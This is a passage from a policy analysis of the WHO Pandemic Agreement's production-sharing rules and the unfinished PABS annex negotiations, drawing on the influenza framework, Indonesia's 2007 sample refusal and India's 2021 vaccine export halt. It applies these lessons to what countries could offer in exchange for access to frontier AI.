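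### The 2011 influenza framework

WHO's member states first agreed such a scheme for influenza. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, wealthy countries ordered most of the vaccine before poorer ones could. In May 2011 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, such as H5N1 bird flu, but not seasonal strains. Companies receive virus samples from a laboratory network that WHO coordinates, and in return sign a contract with WHO called Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2.

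The contract offers a menu. A company that makes influenza vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it
- reserve at least 10 per cent of that vaccine for WHO at an affordable price
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine
- reserve an agreed number of courses at an affordable price
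- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, with affordable royalties
- license its technology free of royalties to those manufacturers or to WHO

The menu made signing easier for companies with different products, but two signatories can owe WHO very different things. A vaccine maker that chooses the donation and the reservation owes 20 per cent of its output. One that chooses the donation and a licence owes 10 per cent, and the licence may yield no vaccine during the emergency if the licensee has no factory ready. WHO can also negotiate each percentage within a range of 5 to 20.

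Manufacturers that use the laboratory network also pay WHO a yearly "partnership contribution". Together they are supposed to cover half the network's running costs, or about $28 million a year at 2010 prices. WHO spends most of the money on preparation, such as training laboratories to detect new strains, and keeps the rest for responding to a pandemic. Poorer countries therefore benefit from the framework even in years without a pandemic.

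WHO has signed contracts with 14 manufacturers, which have promised it up to 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine output. It expects this to yield about 420 million doses, enough for 210 million people if each needs two. The estimate depends on how much vaccine the companies could make after switching their factories from seasonal to pandemic strains, so the actual number of doses could be much lower or higher.

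No influenza pandemic has yet tested the framework, and COVID-19 did not test it because a coronavirus causes that disease. The 14 contracts are good evidence that companies will promise a share of their output in advance, but nobody knows whether the companies would ship a tenth of it to WHO while their own governments were short of vaccine.

### What Article 12 requires

The WHO Pandemic Agreement would extend reserved shares to other pathogens, and to treatments and diagnostic tests as well as vaccines. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025 (full text in WHO, 2025). A fixed share of real-time production was one of developing countries' main requests, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). Negotiators settled this before the final day, when technology transfer was the last point in dispute.

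Only states and regional organisations such as the European Union can become parties to the agreement. Article 12 sets up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, in which countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive some of the resulting products. "Each participating manufacturer" must supply those products under a legally binding contract with WHO. A footnote leaves the definition of that term to an annex that states have yet to agree on.

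As the treaty text stands, a drug company that never signs a contract has no duty to reserve production for WHO, even if it is based in a country that joins. News reports often describe the duty as broader. *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest*, for example, describes a 20 per cent duty on every drug company based in a country that joins.

The duty begins when WHO determines that there is a pandemic emergency, a category that countries added to the International Health Regulations in 2024. The disease must need a coordinated international response. It must also either be spreading widely across several states, overwhelming their health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing all this. WHO could therefore make the determination before health systems were overwhelmed.

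For a lesser emergency, called a public health emergency of international concern, Article 12 requires only that the annex include "options" for access to products. WHO declared this kind of emergency over mpox in 2022 and 2024. Similar outbreaks would probably not trigger the 20 per cent share, even though the countries affected by mpox were short of vaccine.

In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give WHO "rapid access targeting 20% of their real time production" of products for the disease. It must donate at least 10 per cent of its production. It reserves the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at "affordable prices", and this reserved share can vary with the manufacturer's nature and capacity. Because only the donation has a fixed minimum, a small manufacturer could argue that it can reserve only 3 per cent for sale to WHO, for a total of 13 per cent, but it could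 not donate less than 10 per cent.

These are the first two items on the influenza menu, and Article 12 makes both standard instead of optional. Some other items reappear as extras, and the annex must include options for licences to manufacturers in developing countries and for technology transfer, but only on terms the company accepts.

WHO would distribute the products "on the basis of public health risk and need", with particular attention to developing countries. COVAX began by allocating doses in proportion to population, and its experience suggests the new criterion is better. But somebody still has to turn that criterion into a formula. The text has no rule for weighing a country with many deaths against one with few vaccinated health workers, or for whether to count doses a country has bought for itself. A Global Supply Chain and Logistics Network may handle distribution, and the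 parties will decide how that network works at their first conference after the agreement takes effect.

Other articles respond to problems COVAX had with donated doses. Under Article 14, governments that share products should avoid earmarking them, leave enough time before they expire, and send large and predictable volumes. They should also consider setting aside part of what they buy for countries in difficulty. The verbs in these provisions are "endeavour" and "consider", so a government could comply without sending anything. The manufacturers' contracts are the only part of the agreement likely to produce a definite number of doses.

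### Fifty million doses a month

Suppose a participating manufacturer produces 50 million doses of a pandemic vaccine each month. At the full 20 per cent, WHO receives 10 million of them. At least 5 million are free, and WHO can buy the rest at an affordable price.

Now suppose the same company has no contract for a real-time share. It first fills advance orders from wealthy governments for 400 million doses, then a fixed order for 120 million from a joint buyer for poorer countries. The table compares the total doses that reach the joint buyer under each arrangement.

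| End of month | Real-time share of 20% | Of which free, at least | Fixed order, filled last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 5 million | 0 |
| 4 | 40 million | 20 million | 0 |
| 8 | 80 million | 40 million | 0 |
| 9 | 90 million | 45 million | 50 million |
| 10 | 100 million | 50 million | 100 million |
| 11 | 110 million | 55 million | 120 million |
| 12 | 120 million | 60 million | 120 million |

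Both arrangements deliver 120 million doses in the year. But after eight months, the real-time share has supplied enough to give 40 million people two doses each, while the fixed order has supplied none. In most countries, 40 million people would include many nurses, doctors and older people, whose early vaccination prevents the most deaths.

Reserving a share for WHO means wealthy buyers wait longer. They receive 40 million doses a month instead of 50 million, so their 400 million doses arrive by the end of month 10 rather than month 8. A government would find that delay hard to accept during a pandemic, which is a good reason to agree on the share beforehand.

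Factories rarely reach full output at once. If this one made 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 million doses in its first five months, WHO would receive 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 million, or 24 million in all. Neither side would have to forecast production, because the quantity owed rises and falls with output. A contaminated batch or a broken machine would reduce WHO's supply by the same proportion as everyone else's. When vaccine production fell short, COVAX bore most of the shortfall, even though its fixed orders were supposed to give it more certainty than a share of output would.

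A share of every signatory's output would also spare WHO from guessing which vaccine will work, as COVAX had to do in 2020. Under Article 12, WHO would automatically have a claim on whichever products succeeded and would need no money for the donated part.

A fifth of the roughly 8 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses that people had received by December 2021 is about 1.6 billion, compared with the almost 1 billion that COVAX delivered. The gain would have been largest in the first half of 2021, when COVAX had very few doses. But 1.6 billion is an upper limit, because reaching it would have required every manufacturer in the world to sign and no government to stop a shipment.

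The share guarantees an early minimum supply, but even the full share would not have produced equality. Roughly half of the world's people live in the 92 countries for which donors funded COVAX vaccines. If WHO had sent those countries the whole fifth, they would still have needed to buy or be given a large part of the other four-fifths to catch up with richer countries.

### An agreement waiting for its annex

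These provisions have no legal force yet. Article 31 opens the agreement for signature only after the World Health Assembly adopts the PABS annex, and the agreement takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. If a pandemic emergency comes first, the Assembly's resolution urges governments to follow the agreement voluntarily. Most governments also shared vaccine voluntarily during COVID-19.

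The Assembly gave a working group until May 2026 to finish the annex. The group's leaders released a first draft in October 2025. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2025), in *An Unequal and Incomplete PABS System*, objected that the draft contained no standard terms for the contracts. They write for Third World Network, a campaign group that supports the developing countries' position and publishes some of the most detailed accounts of the talks.

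A round of talks in March 2026 ended without agreement, and on 1 May WHO (2026) announced that members needed more time. Later that month the Assembly extended the talks to May 2027 and allowed for a special session if the group finished before the end of 2026. Buder (2026) found in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing for Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, that people close to the negotiations thought the group was unlikely to finish that early.

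The ninth round ended in Geneva on 13 November 2026, again without an agreed text. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits. His new French co-chair, Anne-Claire Amprou, called the talks constructive. Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March 2027. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms the May deadline.

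Four days after the round ended, *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO* (Patnaik, 2026) described how the talks were becoming entangled with the election of WHO's next director-general. Members will vote in May 2027 too, and the election could encourage them to finish the annex or distract them from it.

Ratification will add more time. WHO's tobacco control convention, which needed 40 ratifications, took effect 21 months after the Assembly adopted it in 2003. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029 if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, and possibly later, because the agreement needs 60 ratifications.

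### The federated and hybrid models

The main disagreement is about when a company has to sign a contract with WHO. In July 2026 the African Group and the European Union each presented a model of the whole system. Buder's comparison shows that the two models have much in common. Both would move physical samples through a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates, and both would store genetic data in databases that WHO recognises. Each sample and any genetic sequence made from it would carry the same permanent identifier, so that WHO could trace a product's origin. Both models also include binding contracts.

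The table shows the differences. It draws on Buder and on two more detailed accounts, *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) and Third World Network's *WHO* (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026).

| | African Group: federated model | European Union: hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the genetic data | The country that supplied it, ideally in a national database | Existing databases, including some open to anonymous users |
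| How a researcher gets the data | Registers once with a central WHO hub, which passes each request to the country or region holding the data | Registers, or just clicks to accept terms, depending on the database |
| Whether the raw data can leave | Only if the country that supplied it agrees | Usually, depending on the database |
| When a company signs a benefit-sharing contract | Before it gets access | Before access, later or not at all, depending on the route |

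The European Union labels its three routes by colour. On the red route, a company signs a PABS contract before it receives a sample. On the orange route, it receives the sample after promising to sign one. On the green route, it signs only a shipping agreement, which covers matters such as safe handling and does not require it to share products. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan point out that the orange route sets no deadline for signing and no penalty for failing to sign.

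The order of these steps is crucial for a reserved share of production. Under the federated model, WHO would hold a signed contract before the company had anything to sell. On the green route, WHO might not approach a company until it already had a successful vaccine and a long list of wealthy customers. COVAX was in much the same position in 2020 and 2021, and it did badly. The orange route could end the same way if companies put off signing until their product was ready.

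The hybrid model's supporters have a reasonable argument based on how scientists share data. Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention told Civicus, in an interview that Cullinan quotes, that researchers used a range of platforms during recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks, some of which require registration and some of which do not. Finch thinks a hybrid system best fits this practice and could bring in a wider range of benefits, but says it should include enforceable duties to share those benefits and identifiers that show how people use the data.

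European governments also worry that the federated model would slow research. The African Group replies that a European network for human genetic data works similarly across 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. That is fast enough for most purposes. A more serious difficulty is that a company designing a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence probably needs the sequence itself, and a country could refuse to release it from the database.

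WHO staff presented a third model, meant to combine the others. Delegates from both developed and developing countries told Shashikant and Ramakrishnan that the model misrepresented their positions, and it attracted little interest.

### Standard contracts or separate deals

The second large dispute is over how much of each contract the annex should fix. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, mostly from the African Group and a coalition called the Group for Equity, submitted complete draft contracts. They want every company to sign the same terms. Under the alternative, the annex would set minimum requirements and WHO would negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

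Under the African Group's proposed contract, a company would donate 10 per cent of its products to WHO and sell it another 10 per cent at cost, Cullinan reports. This is stricter than Article 12 because it turns the 20 per cent target into a fixed amount and replaces "affordable prices" with a price that an accountant could in principle check.

According to Buder, the European Union and other industrialised countries argue that uniform duties from the earliest stage of research would burden small companies and slow development. They also fear that companies and scientists would avoid the system. These are fair concerns about the paperwork and yearly payments. They are less convincing as objections to the reserved share, because it is 20 per cent of production, and a university or small research company that manufactures nothing would not owe anything.

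Developing countries' main argument is that promises made after a product exists are worth little. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) collects these countries' statements to the World Health Assembly in May 2026. South Africa's delegate said, "Good intentions do not vaccinate anyone." Pakistan called standard contracts the system's "legal teeth". Namibia objected to drafts in which countries "shall" share pathogens while companies have "options" for sharing benefits.

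The Assembly's May decision moved some way towards this position by adding binding contracts to what the working group must produce. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the start of the September round brought up binding contracts.

The influenza framework suggests a possible compromise, since its standard contract still leaves companies some choice. Companies could choose what to offer on licences, training and research partnerships, but all would reserve the same share of production. If each company negotiated a separate deal, WHO would have to compare unequal promises, and a company that signed early might resent a rival that held out for better terms.

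Negotiators have also not settled which pathogens the system covers. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, found that at the September round they broadly agreed to combine a list of known pathogens with criteria for judging new ones. But most developed countries wanted the definition to say "including" these pathogens, so that it could cover others, while many developing countries wanted "comprised of", so that everyone would know exactly when duties applied. The group also deleted a note about whether to exclude influenza. If the annex covers influenza, negotiators will have to specify how its 20 per cent share fits with the promises the 14 manufacturers have already made.

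Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that cause smaller outbreaks but would not commit to sharing products during those outbreaks. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that countries like theirs could not accept a duty to share samples without early contracts and early benefits.

### Companies and states outside the system

Even a good annex would apply only to companies that sign. WHO's share of the world's supply would be:

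share of world supply = share in each contract × signatories' share of world output

If signatories make 60 per cent of the world's vaccine and each hands over 20 per cent of its output, WHO receives 12 per cent of the world's supply. A company that stays out can sell everything it makes to the highest bidder, so the system puts its members at a disadvantage unless companies that stay out also lose something.

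Under the current plan, companies that stay out lose access to samples and data. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that this gives WHO little leverage, because companies can often get the pathogen elsewhere. Love proposes that governments require a company to sign a contract with WHO before it can sell a pandemic product. If the main vaccine-buying countries all did this, very few manufacturers could refuse. But a government desperate for vaccine might waive the requirement, and the richest countries would be under the least pressure to enforce it.

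New companies are especially hard to sign up in advance. Influenza vaccine makers are mostly established businesses that need new virus strains from WHO's network every year, so WHO knows whom to approach. But Moderna and BioNTech had never brought a vaccine to market before COVID-19, and WHO could not have signed up every small biotechnology company in 2019 in case one of them went on to make a pandemic vaccine. A rule that applied at the point of sale would cover such companies whenever they appeared.

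The United States had announced that it was leaving WHO and took no part in the agreement. Pfizer and Moderna, both American companies, could each still sign a contract with WHO, since Article 12 does not require a company's home state to be a party. But the American government would have no duty under the agreement to let the doses leave the country, and an export ban could stop them even if the company had contracted to supply them.

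The position of other large producers is more encouraging. China and India, whose manufacturers supplied a large part of the world's COVID-19 vaccine, both belong to the Group for Equity, which has called for binding contracts. Governments that demand such contracts in Geneva would find it awkward to excuse their own companies from signing them.

### Price and output

The adopted text does not define an "affordable" price. The term could mean the cost of production, the lowest price any customer pays, or whatever each country can afford. On the COVID-19 figures, the half of the share that had to be paid for would have been 800 million doses, so each extra dollar per dose would have cost WHO, its donors or the recipient countries $800 million. If none of them could pay, the company could presumably sell the reserved doses to someone else, and WHO's share would fall from 20 per cent of production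 towards the 10 per cent that is donated.

The agreement sets up a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to help countries pay for preparedness and emergency response, but it commits no particular sum. The parties have a year after the agreement takes effect to settle the mechanism's terms. A fund already holding cash, with authority to buy the reserved doses on the first day, would make the second 10 per cent far more dependable. Selling at cost, as the African Group proposes, would lower the bill, but somebody would have to verify the cost, and Novartis's pricing of Coartem shows how hard that is for outsiders.

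A percentage share also has to be based on a quantity that both sides can measure. Article 12 refers to "real time production" but doesn't specify whether this means bulk vaccine, finished vials, or only vials that have passed their safety tests. It sets no schedule for delivering WHO's share. A manufacturer that delivered every six months could claim to be sharing its output in real time, while WHO waited almost as long as it would for a fixed order.

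WHO would also depend on the company's own figures. If the factory in the earlier example reported 40 million doses a month instead of 50 million, WHO would lose 2 million doses a month and might never find out. Article 12 gives WHO no right to inspect production records, although the contracts could. In many countries, regulators must approve each batch of vaccine before the company can sell it, so their records would provide an independent check. The contracts could require companies to let WHO see those records.

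Production under licence could open a larger gap. If only a vaccine's developer signs a contract, its licensees' output might not count towards the developer's total, and the developer could reduce what it owes by moving production to partners. The Serum Institute of India, for example, made AstraZeneca's vaccine but is a separate company. Either the definition of "participating manufacturer" needs to cover licensees and contract factories, or the developer's contract needs to bind them.

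If a company breaks its promise, WHO's remedies will depend almost entirely on the contract. The agreement's procedure for settling disputes covers only disagreements between parties to the agreement, and it leads to arbitration only if both sides consent. The body that monitors its implementation must be "non-punitive". Even a contract with strong penalties might not help in time, since the pandemic could end before an arbitrator awards damages. A penalty that grew with each week of delay would at least give the company a reason to deliver during the emergency.

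## What recipients give in return for access

Drug companies agreed to reserve influenza vaccine for WHO partly because they needed virus samples from poorer countries. Vaccine makers use samples of new viruses to update their vaccines, and governments use them to watch for a pandemic. For decades, countries had given WHO these samples for free. Indonesia then refused to share its samples unless it got access to the vaccines made from them.

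### Indonesia's refusal

In January 2007 Indonesia decided to stop sending H5N1 bird flu viruses to WHO's reference laboratories. WHO badly needed the samples because the virus had hit Indonesia hard. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traces the dispute to an Australian company that developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given WHO. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. According to CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*, Indonesia's main concern was that companies in wealthy countries turned free samples into products that the supplying countries could not afford.

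Indonesia had a plausible legal case. No treaty governed WHO's influenza network, and the international health regulations then in force did not cover influenza. Indonesia also drew on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which lets each country decide who may use the genetic resources in its territory and on what terms. Fidler doubts that the convention fits, because its drafters wanted to reward countries for looking after useful plants and animals, whereas bird flu had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it. The United States argued that revised health regulations, due to take effect that June, would require countries to share samples without preconditions. But the revised text obliges countries to provide "public health information" without expressly requiring them to share samples.

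Withholding samples was also dangerous for Indonesia. WHO's David Heymann warned that vaccines might not match the strain infecting Indonesians, according to WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples*.

In February 2007 Indonesia and the American company Baxter signed a memorandum on possibly developing a vaccine for the Indonesian market. The memorandum was not a contract and gave Baxter no exclusive rights, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness In Global System* (2007). In March the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards vaccine factories and a stockpile. Later that month Indonesia promised to resume sharing virus samples immediately in return for a framework that would give developing countries more vaccine, Devex (2007) reported. But Garrett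 and Fidler found in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (2007) that Indonesia withheld samples for most of the year and resumed only some sharing in September.

Indonesia's larger gain was a World Health Assembly resolution in May 2007. In it, member states recognised each state's sovereign right over its biological resources. They asked WHO to create a vaccine stockpile, propose ways to distribute pandemic vaccine fairly at affordable prices, and draft standard terms for sharing viruses. These requests gave Indonesia no enforceable right to vaccine, but they started the negotiations that produced the 2011 influenza framework.

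The 2009 influenza pandemic showed the limits of this leverage. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010) describes how countries with cases of the new H1N1 strain gave WHO samples without asking for anything in return, and how rich countries bought almost all the vaccine. Rich countries promised donations only after learning that adults needed one dose instead of two and that the virus was mild. Even then, the United States postponed its donation because Americans at high risk were still waiting for the vaccine.

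Fidler thought a global framework on access was unlikely, partly because rich countries wanted to stay free to place advance orders. WHO's members adopted one for influenza a year later. Indonesia's refusal seems to have achieved more than he expected, although the unequal distribution of vaccine in 2009 probably helped too.

### Samples and data in exchange for products

Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement extends this bargain, which lawyers call access and benefit-sharing, to other pathogens.

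A group of legal scholars argued in 2023, while governments were drafting the agreement, that an exchange of this kind cannot deliver equity. Their argument rests on five premises:

- Trading samples for vaccine turns countries and companies with a common interest in stopping a disease into buyers and sellers. Countries try to get as much as they can for their samples, and companies try to give as little as they can.
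- Neither side has to use the common system. A company can look for the pathogen elsewhere, and a country can make a private deal.
- WHO has to distribute vaccine according to need, so a country that shares its samples receives nothing it would not have received anyway.
- Such exchanges have a poor record. The Convention on Biological Diversity has raised little money for conservation in three decades, and some companies received samples under the influenza framework without signing a benefit-sharing contract.
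- Equity requires giving most to the people in greatest need, whatever their governments have to trade.

The scholars conclude that WHO should separate pathogen sharing from vaccine access. Countries would share pathogens because everyone benefits from tracking them, and poorer countries would receive vaccines because they need them. A permanent, reformed version of COVAX would buy the doses, perhaps funded by a levy on drug companies.

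Most of these premises are sound, but they show only that the exchange works badly. The alternative depends on rich governments paying without getting anything specific in return, and they were slow to do so in 2009 and 2021. The scholars accept that a fair system for distributing vaccines has to come first, so that poorer countries no longer have to rely on samples as their only bargaining chip. Developing countries could agree with that and still refuse to give up the link before the new system exists.

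They defended the link at the September 2026 talks, which Cullinan covered. The European Union's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, replied that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, rejected replacing the link with voluntary contributions or goodwill. Guyana wanted to avoid improvised negotiations during a pandemic. The legal scholars also dislike the transaction, but they think it gives poorer countries too little, while the European Union worries that standard contracts would require too much of companies.

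Sharing can also carry a penalty. Masisi and Weinstein (2026), in *An Equitable Pandemic Agreement is a Global Public Good*, recall that Botswana and South Africa faced travel bans within days of reporting the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in late 2021. Masisi was Botswana's president at the time. The prospect of receiving vaccine later may not outweigh an immediate loss of trade and tourism, which supports the scholars' doubts about the incentive. The risk of such losses also helps explain why the countries concerned want the benefits in a binding contract.

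### How long a pathogen gives a country leverage

A country with no useful pathogen would still receive vaccine under Article 12, because WHO would distribute it by risk and need. Nobody knows where the next dangerous virus will emerge, so every country's promise to share pathogens has some value before an outbreak. If each country negotiated alone, as Indonesia did with Baxter, most would have no useful pathogen to offer.

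Even a country that has the virus may not have leverage for long. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* gives the example of Zika in 2016, when Brazil's laws on genetic resources delayed access to samples. American government researchers could easily obtain the virus once it reached Puerto Rico, and the paper describes the negotiations with Brazil as redundant. A pandemic virus spreads across borders, so one country's samples lose their bargaining value just as its people start to need the vaccine.

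Open genetic data is another problem, because for some vaccines a company needs only the virus's genetic sequence. A company that can download the sequence without signing a contract has little reason to promise WHO anything. The permanent identifiers in the African and European models would not solve this because, as Buder points out, an identifier alone creates no legal obligation. Love doubts that tracking how companies use the data is practical and warns that restricting access would hinder scientists who need to work together quickly.

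Love proposes enforcing benefit-sharing when a company seeks permission to sell its product, which avoids both problems. A government can refuse permission regardless of where the company got the virus or its sequence. Its leverage comes from the country's market, which stays valuable after the virus has spread. This model is more useful for AI than the exchange of pathogens for benefits, because countries without frontier developers have no equivalent of a virus sample to offer.

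### What countries could offer for AI access

Under most proposals for sharing AI, recipients would be expected to behave in a certain way in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report by Dennis and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives four reasons a state with frontier developers might share AI out of self-interest. Sharing could persuade other countries to adopt safety standards, reduce the pressure to race, improve collective security by helping others defend against cyberattacks, or strengthen the state's partnerships. In return, a partner might offer diplomatic support or enforce export controls against a rival.

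Compliance with safety rules is the most developed of these offers. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would allow exports of large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency found compliant. Recipients would have to regulate frontier AI, track their chips and perhaps eventually admit inspectors to their largest data centres. In return they would get chips, but they would still need a model to run on them.

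The nuclear precedent is encouraging on membership, since 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to the atomic agency. But the agency was founded in 1957, and its members did not agree on a model for inspections until the early 1970s. An offer to accept inspections is also worth more from a Gulf state with large data centres than from a country with none, which gives up little. Suppliers may still want small countries to join. Belfield worries that a state outside the rules could become a "compute haven", a base for developers who want to avoid regulation.

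Recipients could also offer to restrain their own AI development. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a state might gain more from a reliable share of someone else's AI than from a risky race it would probably lose. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, by Michel Justen, considers what the United States might ask for in return for sharing AI. Allies could get monitored access to private American models if they took steps at home to stop weaponised AI from spreading. A competitor might stop some high-risk development in return for AI suited mainly to defence.

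Few countries could make a valuable promise of restraint, because most cannot afford to build a frontier model. Justen warns that offering access in return for restraint might also lead governments to speed up their AI programmes so that they have more to bargain with. Sharing technology could also bring a lagging state close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile, a risk that Dennis and colleagues draw from models of AI competition.

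Countries that supply the chip industry are in a stronger position. Belfield finds that many steps in making advanced chips each depend on a single company, and that these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Justen suggests that the United States could offer Taiwan protection and money in return for continued supplies and firmer export controls. But these supplier economies are mostly rich, and poorer countries cannot copy their position.

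Poorer countries might instead offer minerals, data or sites for data centres. Developers' suppliers can stockpile many minerals or buy them elsewhere. Data is like a genetic sequence in that the developer keeps its copy whatever happens later. A data centre gives its host more lasting influence because it needs electricity every day. Belfield projected in 2024 that a single training run could need 5 gigawatts by 2030, roughly the demand of a city of a million people. But the owner could still move some work elsewhere if relations with the host worsened.

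A large customer base also gives a country leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suggest that India could demand better terms because it was OpenAI's second-largest market and an important source of growth for Google. They hope India would use this position to help other countries too, though it might negotiate only for itself.

### Monitored access as a trade

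Suppliers have good reasons to offer monitored access in exchange for these concessions. Through an API, they can offer a model one to three generations old, filter its answers, limit its speed, and restrict how many copies run at once. They can also watch for misuse and cut a user off. Justen calls such access benefit-sharing because it gives the recipient something useful without greatly changing the balance of power. Handing over a frontier model's weights would be power-sharing, since the recipient could then act independently.

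The same controls make monitored access a risky form of compensation for the recipient. A country that dismantles its own AI programme may need years to rebuild it, while the supplier can end access in minutes. Justen acknowledges that the supplier's promise must be more credible when it can revoke the benefit than when it cannot, as with cash already paid.

Part of Justen's answer is to proceed in small, reversible steps. China, for example, could pause some frontier development without dismantling its programme, and restart if the United States broke the deal. The parties could also agree on penalties in advance, or deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if they defaulted. For example, if a supplier deposited $500 million and then cut a country off without good cause, the country could use the money to pay for another service, provided a suitable one existed. Justen accepts that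 such methods could fail if advanced AI made one state so powerful that it could break its promises with few consequences.

### The coercion objection

A powerful state could use the promise of access to AI to press weaker ones into a bad bargain. Dennis and colleagues describe how it might restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. Or it might offer generous terms at first, wait until hospitals and ministries depended on its models, then threaten to withdraw the models. Wiaterek and Snoeij fear that sharing AI will entrench such dependence, and point to the poor record of earlier promises to share the benefits of medical research and space exploration.

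Belfield anticipates a related complaint, that a Secure Chips Agreement would divide the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. With China in mind, he replies that American export controls already deny some countries advanced chips. The agreement would at least give them a way to regain access by proving that they follow the rules.

That is a reasonable defence if the restrictions have a sound security purpose, but not if the supplier imposed them in order to sell relief from them. A fairer test compares the deal with what the country would have had with neither the restrictions nor the agreement. For ordinary AI services, that could be substantial access, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries in January 2025. A treaty that made this commercial access depend on inspections would leave many countries worse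 off. A treaty that attached conditions only to extra access, such as cheaper use or newer models, would be easier to defend.

Safety conditions can also protect the recipient. Dennis and colleagues note that poorer countries have fewer resources to deal with an AI-assisted attack, so they too benefit from rules against misuse. But this argument cannot justify every condition. Requiring a country to use only the supplier's cloud service, for example, may do more for the supplier's revenue than for anyone's safety. Recipients could more easily resist such terms if they helped write the rules. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN survey of seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, which found that 118 countries took part in none of them.

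### Which offers keep their value

Once access begins, a recipient keeps its leverage only if the supplier still needs something from it. The table compares the main offers on that point.

| Offer | Countries able to make it | Its value once access has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Most | Low for data already copied; new data may still be useful |
| A vote or public endorsement | All | Low, unless the supplier needs repeated support |
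| Closing an AI programme | Very few | Low for the recipient, because restarting is slow |
| Pausing an AI programme | Very few | Moderate, because the recipient can resume |
| Accepting inspections | Mainly countries with large data centres | Moderate to high while the data centres operate |
| Electricity for data centres | Countries with power to spare | Moderate to high until the operator can move |
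| Chipmaking equipment and parts | A handful | High, because each new generation needs them |
| Access to customers | Large markets, or small ones acting together | High while the supplier earns money there |

Chip supplies are the most lasting source of leverage. Belfield observes that AI companies cannot end their dependence on them by stockpiling, because old chips quickly fall behind new ones. For most countries, however, access to customers is more realistic leverage. A small country would have to negotiate with others, as Latin American governments did when they bought vaccines together. The threat to exclude a supplier is also credible only if users have an alternative, such as a rival's service or a good open-weight model. Otherwise, the government would be cutting off its own hospitals and businesses from AI.

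The treaty could give countries with large data centres some continuing leverage by suspending their duty to admit inspectors whenever the supplier wrongfully cut off their access to AI. But other countries, as well as the supplier, would then lose the assurance that inspections provide, so it might be better to continue the inspections and make the supplier pay for the breach.

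## Export bans and access cut off by the host state

A supply contract binds the producer and the buyer, but not the producer's government. If that government forbids a delivery, the producer has to obey, and many contracts excuse a party that the law prevents from performing. The buyer then doesn't receive the goods and often has nobody to sue. COVAX was in this position for much of 2021, after India stopped exporting vaccine. In 2026, users of two American AI models lost access in a single evening.

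### India's suspension of vaccine exports

COVAX expected the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence, to produce most of its 2021 supply (Taylor, *Will India's export controls doom supply for low- and middle-income countries?*, 2021). The company's contract with Gavi covered 64 lower-income participants, including India, according to Gavi's *COVAX updates participants on delivery delays for vaccines* (2021).

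On 21 February 2021, the Serum Institute announced that it would make vaccine for India before filling orders from the rest of the world. Fortune (2021) expected this to delay shipments to dozens of countries. In March, a new wave of infections hit India. *India delays big exports of AstraZeneca vaccine* (Farzan, 2021) reported that the health ministry had told the company to put the Indian government ahead of its export commitments. The government would take all 60 million doses due in April.

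India stopped issuing the licences that exporters of the AstraZeneca vaccine needed, though officials did not call this a ban. UNICEF wrote of "a setback in securing export licences", according to BusinessWorld's *India delays exports of Astra shot*. A treaty clause that prohibited only formal export bans would therefore not have covered the licensing halt that delayed the vaccines.

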